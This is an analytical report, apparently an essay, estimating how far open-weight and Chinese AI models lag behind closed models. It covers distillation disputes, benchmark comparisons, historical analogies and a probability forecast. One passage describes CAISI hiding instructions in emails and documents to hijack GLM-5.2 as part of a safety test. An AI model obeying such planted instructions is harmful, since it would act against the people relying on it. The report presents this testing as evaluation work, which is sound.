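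### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, the follower sends the leader's model many questions and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It discards bad answers, for example by checking solutions to mathematics problems, and trains its own model to produce the rest. The follower's model learns from these worked solutions, without the great deal of expensive trial and error that the leader's model may have needed.

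According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil a capable reasoning model, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. At $20 per million tokens, roughly the price of Claude Opus 5.5, those 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which would cost $2 million at the same price.

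Distillation works less well for small models, especially on hard problems. DeepSeek distilled one of its models into versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The version with 32 billion weights scored 94% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 84%. On AIME, a mathematics competition with harder problems, they scored 73% and 29%.

Companies routinely distil their own models without objection. The dispute is over companies that train on the outputs of a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of use forbid it.

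### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek that month, and Anthropic accused Alibaba in June.

The NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September with a joint warning about American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government probably knew about this, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi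 K3.

The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but the advisory's summary doesn't quantify either effect. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That is a fair objection to treating the figure as the cost of the whole project. But at the prices above, even 100 billion tokens would raise it by less than half, so buying the answers would account for only part of the difference between $5.6 million and the higher outside estimates.

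The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 is hard to interpret because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both came out months after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (2026) asked about the advisory. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry's two replies are not fully consistent, since the second would defend the companies even if the claims were true.

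Moonshot had already denied a similar accusation in July. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and owed its performance to original design work (National Business Daily, 2026). The company says its design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, released a year earlier. Based on the estimates above, that is about the improvement one would expect from a year of ordinary progress.

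*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes a researcher who found genuine innovations in K3, but also reports that an earlier Moonshot model, K2.5, sometimes referred to itself as Claude. This suggests that K2.5's training data included Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how they got there, because people post such answers all over the internet.

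According to National Business Daily, even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, accepted in July that distillation could not explain K3's performance. But on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Both statements can be true if Moonshot distilled American models and also did a great deal of its own work.

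The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) sees K3.1 Pro as evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend on distillation, because the model improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. This is suggestive, but Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so the newer model would have inherited anything K3 had learned from Claude.

American companies disagree about how to respond. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter defending distillation as an essential technique and asking for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction, according to Caixin Global. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta distils models itself, so both would lose from broad restrictions.

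### How much distillation and talent help

*Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether followers can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, roughly what many Chinese companies face. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To close the gap, a follower needs an advantage that the leader doesn't share.

Chinese companies don't seem to have an advantage in talent over the richest AI companies. They have excellent researchers, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to look for efficient methods. But the richest companies can hire from anywhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Anthropic also have more compute for testing ideas. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including transformer-based language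 models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Followers gain more than leaders from copying published or leaked ideas, but leaders copy too. They read smaller companies' papers and can inspect open-weight models, and researchers move between leaders and followers. The industrial imitators Mansfield studied usually saved money by copying a product whose maker had at least temporarily stopped developing it, whereas leading AI companies keep developing theirs.

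Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps the company with the weaker model. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI seems to have distilled from GPT-5, is probably several times smaller, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini does noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

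If distillation divides the compute a follower needs by D, the formula becomes

t = ln(B/D) / (ln r + ln h).

With B at 10, r at 3, h at 4.1 and D at 3, the lag is about six months, compared with 11 months without distillation. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that distillation shortened the lag. An r of 12 with no distillation would also give seven months. A B of 10 may also be too high, because it is the gap in total compute, and the gap between individual training runs may be smaller.

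A follower also can't start distilling until it can query the leader's model, so distillation helps little with a capability that the leader uses only internally or offers only to selected customers. On the assumptions above, a leader that kept its best model to itself would lengthen the follower's lag by about five months but give up most of the revenue from selling access.

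## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Measurements from 2026 put open-weight models between two and ten months behind closed ones. Much of this range comes from differences in method. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is two months behind by one measure and eight by another.

### How to compute a lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, a general scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka's figures of 64 and 93 days for the model both count from 1 September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach that score. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, another 29 days later, which brings the count to 93.

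The lag therefore grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after Kimi K3. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114. Lags measured on release dates are therefore the smallest in each cycle.

Comparisons over several years need a common scale, because most tests become too easy within months or years. Artificial Analysis and CAISI use item response theory, a statistical method familiar from school exams. It gives each model an ability C and each task a difficulty D. On CAISI's scale, a simple version of the formula is

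odds of success = 10^((C − D)/400).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has even odds of solving it. A model 400 points above the difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Fitting such a formula to thousands of results puts two models on one scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar method of linking tests, which underlies Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

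### The results side by side

An analysis posted online in 2026 compared models on 17 separate tests rather than on a combined index. It set thresholds on each test, usually every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Nine of the tests were public. The other eight were at least partly private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the questions. The table compares its results with those of the main alternatives.

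| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests | 8 |
| Analysis of 17 tests | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 tests | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, daily average since January | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
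| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

The hacking results agree fairly well, although the testers used different tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports on another hacking test, in which Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The results for general ability vary much more.

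### How the choice of index and rules changes the answer

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index, another scale from Artificial Analysis. On that index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind closed models at release, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the model was five months behind.

The indexes also disagree about earlier models. The Intelligence Index matches DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of 9.8 months. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 132 and Claude 3 Opus 127. The closed model that V3 had yet to match there was OpenAI's o1-preview, which gives a lag of about three and a half months. The Intelligence Index uses tests that are hard for today's models, and older models score so low on them that their ranking is partly noise.

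Even two scales from the same company can rank models differently. K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 are equal on the Progress Index, but K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Intelligence Index. According to Willison, it scored 55 when it became available as a hosted model on 23 October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier.

The treatment of near-ties also matters. Epoch's figure of four months counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open-weight model has to have the higher score, the same data give six months. The gap in points supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points from January to May 2026, and the best closed score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so closed models would have needed

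8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to make that much progress.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking depends on how reliably they have to succeed. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an evaluation published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. Its weights were released on 27 July, less than four months after Claude Mythos Preview first completed the attack. But by then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

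K3 did worse on a test of writing attacks against the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program. The best closed models managed it in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 managed it in none. Nobody could yet compute K3's lag on that skill, because no open-weight model in the comparison had it. Such lags cover only levels that open-weight models have already reached, so they don't measure how long closed models will keep their current lead.

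### Biases that make the lag look too short

Developers can tune a model to public tests by training it on very similar tasks, which raises its score more than its usefulness. If developers of open-weight models do this more than their closed competitors, public tests will understate the lag. The analysis of 17 tests fits this explanation, since it found a lag almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

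CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model trailed the closed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. Tuning to the public test may not explain all of the difference, because the tests require different skills and the public one leaves less room for strong models to differ. Still, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

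Test scores can also miss problems that appear in everyday use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on tests they selected, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the software Anthropic has built around Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot reported K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically uses far more text than its American competitors need. He thinks K3 was at least four months behind and guesses six.

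Other evidence from users favours K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 at programming the visible parts of websites in tests by Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. An open-weight model's lag behind the leader can therefore range from nothing to half a year, depending on the kind of customer.

Reliability matters more for some uses than for others. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails and documents the model was reading. It withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. A bank would care about this before giving a model access to customers' accounts, but a criminal who wants help breaking into a company might not.

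The largest hidden bias in these measurements may come from their start date. Most begin when the public can use a closed model, but its developer has the capability earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5, if training ended in mid-February 2026.

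Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026. The lag is 289 days if counted from the estimated end of training for Mythos. Amazon presumably also finished Ergo some time before releasing it, which would make the lag between the two developers shorter than 289 days. But the longer figure is the better measure of how long a capability takes to go from a leading company's computers to a public download.

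### Biases that make the lag look too long

Testers sometimes get worse performance from an open-weight model than its developer can. People who run private tests often use a copy hosted by an outside company, to keep their questions secret from the developer. The model scores lower if that company has set it up badly. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's results. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a special prompt from Z.ai. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

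Most comparisons ignore price. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at The Last Ones. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it lacks a necessary skill.

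Missing results can also make the lag look longer. In October 2025 Epoch had too few scores to rank two new open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, but thought they had probably improved on the best open-weight model in its data. If a test includes more closed models than open-weight ones, a closed model is also more likely to pass a threshold early by luck. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, a private test of advanced mathematics, which may have raised closed models' scores.

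I think the biases that shorten the measured lag are stronger than those that lengthen it. Switching from public to private tests adds about four months, while the known problems with prompts and hosting seem to change scores only modestly. The figures of two to four months are reasonable for public tests. For difficult practical work, six to eight months seems more likely, although outside hosting may have exaggerated some of the lags on private tests.

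### Whether the gap is closing

On Epoch's index, the lag fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V2, the first open-weight model to match it, came about 14 months later. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI reopened the gap that September with o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

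Researchers disagree about what has happened since. The average lag on Epoch's index rose from 3.5 months in the 2025 study to 4 months in the 2026 one. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the 90% interval for the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch switched from averaging over scores to averaging over days between the two studies.

In the analysis of 17 tests, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. On the Intelligence Index, the gap was widest in December 2024 and then narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. These opposite trends start only a month apart, so a forecaster could support either one by choosing which measure to cite.

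Raschka's figures show no steady trend either:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Ergo did not widen the overall gap, because a better model, K3.1 Pro, was already available. Ergo does show that the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

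AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch estimated a gap of 6–7 months in October, but it used a different index, so its figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

Cloutier and colleagues suggest that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the record into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 caught up in 4.8 months. GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5. They conclude that catch-up time halves with each era.

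The cycles are plausible, but the halving rests on three eras, each with its own tests and a few models that Cloutier and colleagues picked. The result for the middle era depends on the tests. Raschka's index has the original R1 matching o1-preview in 130 days, half the time found by Cloutier and colleagues, who counted only the improved version of R1 from May 2025. An open-weight model that catches up with the first closed model of an era may also still be several releases behind the latest one.

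Before Kimi K3 came out, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that he expected the gap to grow. Lambert put the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models. He argued that closed developers were moving into specialised work, such as law and medicine, where the necessary data isn't on the public web. He also argued that followers would find it harder to learn from closed models' outputs, because the training tasks had become more important than the answers. The results of K3 and K3.1 Pro on public tests count against this forecast, but those tests may not measure the kinds of work Lambert had in mind.

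Each month of lag also covers more releases than it used to. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era and every 213 in the first. A follower four months behind today may have missed two releases, compared with one in the previous era.

### The choice to publish

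Every measured lag includes the time between when a developer could publish weights and when it does. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot began selling hosted access. Moonshot chose to wait another 12 days before publishing the weights, which brought the lag to 64 days. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

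A decision not to publish the weights at all can have a much larger effect on the lag. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a hosted model and did not publish its weights. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights that day, the lag would have been about two months. The best open-weight model later that month was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Meta's decision therefore added about three months to the lag, with no change in anyone's technical ability.

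Developers can also remove some of a model's abilities before publishing it. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights, as Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes. The model's lag in hacking is therefore partly intentional and may be a poor guide to what the next open-weight model can do.

Government policy can shorten or lengthen the lag. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, and it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If such reviews delay closed releases, the measured lag will shrink even if open-weight developers are no faster. Reviews that delayed open-weight releases would lengthen it.

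Business reasons may matter more. Lambert argues that very few companies have a financial reason to publish a leading model now that building one costs billions of dollars. Nvidia is the main exception, because people who use open-weight models need chips. Alibaba, which has published many of its models, offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service in September 2025.

If every developer stopped publishing better weights after K3.1 Pro, the lag would grow from 93 days on 3 December 2026 to 458 days a year later. Moonshot's hosted models might still be only two months behind the best American ones.

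## Comparing the cases and combining them into a forecast

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by two to ten months, but that record covers only a few years, when several companies kept publishing strong models. The older technologies spread under other conditions, including official secrecy, patents, export controls and lack of interest, so they give some idea of how the lag might change if conditions in AI changed.

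### The cases side by side

| Case | What the follower must copy | Does the copy work by itself? | Scarce inputs | Tacit knowledge | Law and secrecy | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fuel plants, a design and production skills | No, a design is useless without fuel | Fissile material | High | Secrecy, later a treaty and export controls | 4 years for the first follower, 7 to 61 for others |
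| Jet engines | Alloys, casting and testing methods | An engine does until it wears out, drawings do not | Foundries and test facilities | Very high | Secrecy and limited licensing | 1 to 4 years in the 1940s, about 30 later |
| Stealth aircraft | Most of an advanced aircraft industry | No | Specialised factories and test ranges | High | Military classification | 34 years after the F-117, 12 after the F-22 |
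| Strong cryptography | A method or a program | Yes | Almost none | Low | Secrecy and export controls | 3 to 6 years to rediscover the main methods, days to copy a program |
| Generic drugs | A molecule and a way to make it | Yes, but someone must make every pill | Ingredients and a factory | Moderate, high for biosimilars | Patents and safety approval | About 5 years without product patents, 15 with them |
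| Commercial software | A file, or a program's behaviour | Yes | Few | Low for pirates, moderate for cloners | Copyright | Days for pirates, usually 1 to 3 years for early clones |
| Copying AI weights | A file | Yes | Chips to run it | Low | Licences, and security at closed developers | Hours once the weights are public |
| Reproducing an AI training run | Data, code, methods and the training itself | The finished model does | Far more chips | Moderate to high | Trade secrets and chip export controls | Months for a rich rival, up to 2 years or more for others |

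These lags end at different kinds of events. The nuclear lags end at a first test or weapon, the stealth lags when an aircraft enters service, and most of the drug lags when a regulator approves a product. A twofold difference between rows therefore means little. But the lags range from hours to decades, far more than differences in definition could explain.

The best way to separate the fast cases from the slow ones is by whether the follower can get something that already works and costs almost nothing to copy. Followers who could often needed only days, while those who had to build their own version needed at least months, and usually years.

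Comparing software with bombs can't establish that copying is faster than independent reproduction, because bombs also need scarcer materials, more tacit knowledge and more secrecy. Comparisons within one technology are more convincing. Pirates copied Windows almost at once, while the volunteers behind Wine, who had to imitate how Windows behaves, took 15 years to reach version 1.0. Copying an encryption program took days, but rediscovering the method behind it took over three years. Among language models, LLaMA leaked after a week, while the first open reproduction of GPT-3 took 23 months.

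Some cases count against this dividing line. General Electric had to make every part of its copy of Whittle's jet engine, yet it ran the copy about six months after the drawings arrived. DeepMind had none of GPT-3's weights and trained a better model in seven months. Both companies were already well equipped for the work. When a follower has to build its own version, its existing skills and equipment seem to matter more than how difficult the technology looks to an outsider.

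Other cases were slow even though copying was easy. Most web browsing stayed unencrypted for more than twenty years after the first encrypted pages, and Linux appeared about twenty years after Unix. Patents can delay copies of a pill for a decade after chemists have learned to make it. Easy copying can produce a short lag only if people also want the technology and are free to use it.

### Bostrom's technology races

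In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to match each other in six strategic technologies. The last column of the table below uses Bostrom's dates to show how long a third country took.

| Technology | Leader | Months until the other superpower | Years until a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 | 7 |
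| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 | 5 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 | 8 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 | 42 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 | 9 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 | 9 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. He used the table to ask whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate all the others. A lead of a few months would be decisive if AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, but probably not if this took decades. Bostrom also thought there was a limit to how short lags could get, because a rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

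The short lags in the table are weak evidence about how long imitation takes. The Soviet Union put a person into space one month before the United States did, but both countries had been working on the problem for years, so the lag measures how close the race was. It may be a fair guide to the gap between two leading AI companies. People waiting for a downloadable model are less like a superpower and may be closer to the third countries, which waited a median of eight and a half years.

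Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises Bostrom's chapter and includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, because a small group gains more by selling or leasing a technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. AI companies have mostly behaved as Christiano expected, selling access to their models, which also gives rivals answers to train on.

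### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer's study for RAND compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It is about how governments should control AI, not how fast AI will spread, but two of the features it compares also affect speed: barriers to entering the field and physical things that a government can control. Nuclear technology has both and encryption has neither. Genetic engineering is easy to enter but involves physical materials, such as cell cultures. The internet depends on physical equipment, and entering the field has become easier over time.

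Vermeer concludes that none of the four technologies is a perfect analogue for AI and that the best choice depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear history is useful. If AI poses little risk, the internet is a better model. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer recommends learning from genetic engineering and treats encryption as a warning against aggressive controls.

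This is a sensible way to use analogies because it ties each one to a condition that people can check. AI may also meet the conditions for different analogies at once. For example, a government can count the equipment needed to train a leading model, but anyone with a hard drive can copy a model that has been published.

### Whether analogies improve forecasts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, used eight real conflicts to test whether reasoning from analogies gives accurate predictions, which neither Bostrom nor Vermeer set out to do. An earlier version, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), has the same main results and describes the experiment in more detail.

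Experts read short descriptions of the conflicts, most of them disguised, and chose one of three to six possible outcomes for each. In one conflict, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. In another, artists occupied a gallery and demanded money from their government. Some experts simply made a prediction. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated each one's similarity to the new conflict from 0 to 10, and noted which possible outcome it matched. The researchers then always predicted the outcome matched by the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

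| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more analogies, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts did badly on these problems. A companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), found that they did little better than novices. The structured method beat the experts in seven of the eight conflicts.

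The fixed rule also helped. In 22 cases, experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. Only 25% of those predictions were right, while the rule would have been right in 45% of the cases. Counting all of an expert's analogies instead of only the closest one reduced accuracy to about 40%. With only eight conflicts, this difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to average the lag for nuclear weapons with the lag for pirated software, since the two reflect different conditions and the average would represent neither.

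The evidence for the method is promising but limited. The researchers didn't assign experts to methods at random, and those who could think of several analogies may have been better forecasters anyway. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The experts also predicted decisions, such as whether a takeover would succeed, whereas forecasting diffusion means predicting how long it will take.

### A worked forecast

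Suppose a closed model first shows some new capability on 1 January 2027. How likely is it that anyone will be able to download a model that matches it by 1 January 2028?

The forecaster must first define a match. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack, but much less often than the best closed models, so a forecaster could count it as a match or not. The choice of scale also matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses research which found that models trained with modest computing power eventually converge with the leading ones on some common measures, including test scores that level off near a maximum. On such a test, these models will eventually match the leading one even if it remains better at harder work. The forecast question should therefore specify a test, a score and the number of attempts allowed.

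Let p be the chance that companies go on publishing strong open-weight models, a the chance of a match within a year if they do, and b the chance if they stop. The overall chance is

P = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

As an illustration, let p be 80%, a 90% and b 5%. Then

P = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73,

or 73%.

The 90% is based on AI's own record. Most recent measurements put the lag well under a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead on prominent tests. The 80% is a judgment about what companies and governments will do.

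The 5% covers several less likely routes, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple way to combine them. The model assumes that each route to a capability has a constant rate per year. If the routes are independent, their rates add up to a total λ, and the chance of getting the capability within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For example, if the rate is 0.02 a year for a leak, 0.01 for a theft followed by publication, and 0.02 for a release by a newcomer, the total is 0.05, which gives a 4.9% chance in one year. These rates are guesses, as are the ones in the paper. The routes would also not be independent if something like a government crackdown lowered several rates at once, which could happen.

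The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that open release continues (80%) | 50% gives 48% | 95% gives 86% |
| Chance of a match if it continues (90%) | 60% gives 49% | 98% gives 79% |
| Chance of a match if it stops (5%) | 1% gives 72% | 30% gives 78% |

The forecast depends most on the chance that open release continues. Changing that chance by ten percentage points moves the forecast by 8.5 points. The same change in the chance of a match under continued release moves it by 8 points, while the same change in the chance of a match after a halt moves it by only 2. It is therefore a poor use of a forecaster's time to refine estimates of the current lag at length while giving little thought to whether companies will keep publishing.

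For some capabilities the 90% is too high. An open-weight model may lack a skill entirely, as K3 did with the most serious kind of attack on Chrome. Developers may also publish a model after removing the ability in question, as Moonshot partly did with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Suppose there is a 65% chance of full release, a 15% chance of release with the ability removed, and a 20% chance of a halt. If outsiders have a 40% chance of restoring the ability within the year, the forecast becomes

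0.65 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66.

The same method gives forecasts for other dates. Under continued release, assuming a constant rate of matching from the first day would be unrealistic, because a follower needs perhaps three months just to train a model. If the chance of a match is instead zero for three months, and the rate is constant after that, with a 90% chance of a match by the end of the first year, the overall forecast is 43% by 1 July 2027, passes 50% late that month, and reaches 73% by 1 January 2028 and 82% by 1 January 2029. The second year adds only nine points because by then most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether companies have stopped publishing.

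### The same method in 2020

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. With the inputs above, a forecaster would have given a 73% chance that people could download an equally good model by May 2021. Meta released the first such model, OPT-175B, in May 2022.

The forecast would have failed mainly because it assumed open release. DeepMind's better model would have met the deadline if the company had published its weights. With p at 20% instead of 80%, the forecast falls to 22%.

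Choosing 20% is easy in hindsight. In 2020, a forecaster might have expected OpenAI to publish GPT-3's weights eventually because it had released GPT-2 in stages. Commey calls that release the standard example of a developer using time as a policy tool. The history of ordinary products would have been a better guide. Agarwal and Gort found that competitors took an average of 3.4 years to enter a new market. If the rate is constant, the chance of a match is 25% within one year and 43% within 23 months. But one case can't show that this method is better, and a forecaster who says 73% should be wrong about a quarter of the time.

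A few more cases allow a slightly better check. Open-weight models took 23 months to match GPT-3 and about 14 to match GPT-4. They took between four and nine months to match o1-preview, about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, six to match GPT-5.2, and two to match Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index. K3 completed AISI's network attack less than four months after Claude Mythos Preview. Five of these seven matches (71%) came within a year.

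That is very close to 73%, but the agreement means little. Both failures are early and all five successes are recent, so the chance of success seems to have changed over time. The cases also leave out capabilities that no open-weight model has matched yet. The five recent successes are more relevant to the 90% figure. Laplace's standard rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the record before taking the average. Applied to those five cases, it gives a 6/7, or 86%, chance of success in the next case if companies keep publishing.

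### Analogies chosen to suit a conclusion

Stealth aircraft spread slowly and PGP spread quickly, so a forecaster can find a precedent for either view of how fast AI will spread. Green and Armstrong suspect that people without a fixed procedure for using analogies stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their forecast.

A procedure doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to describe the case and pick the analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the global warming alarm movement. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the general approach as appealing but the execution as disturbingly flawed. The description of the case is already a problem, because people who look for analogies to an "alarm" are likely to think of false alarms.

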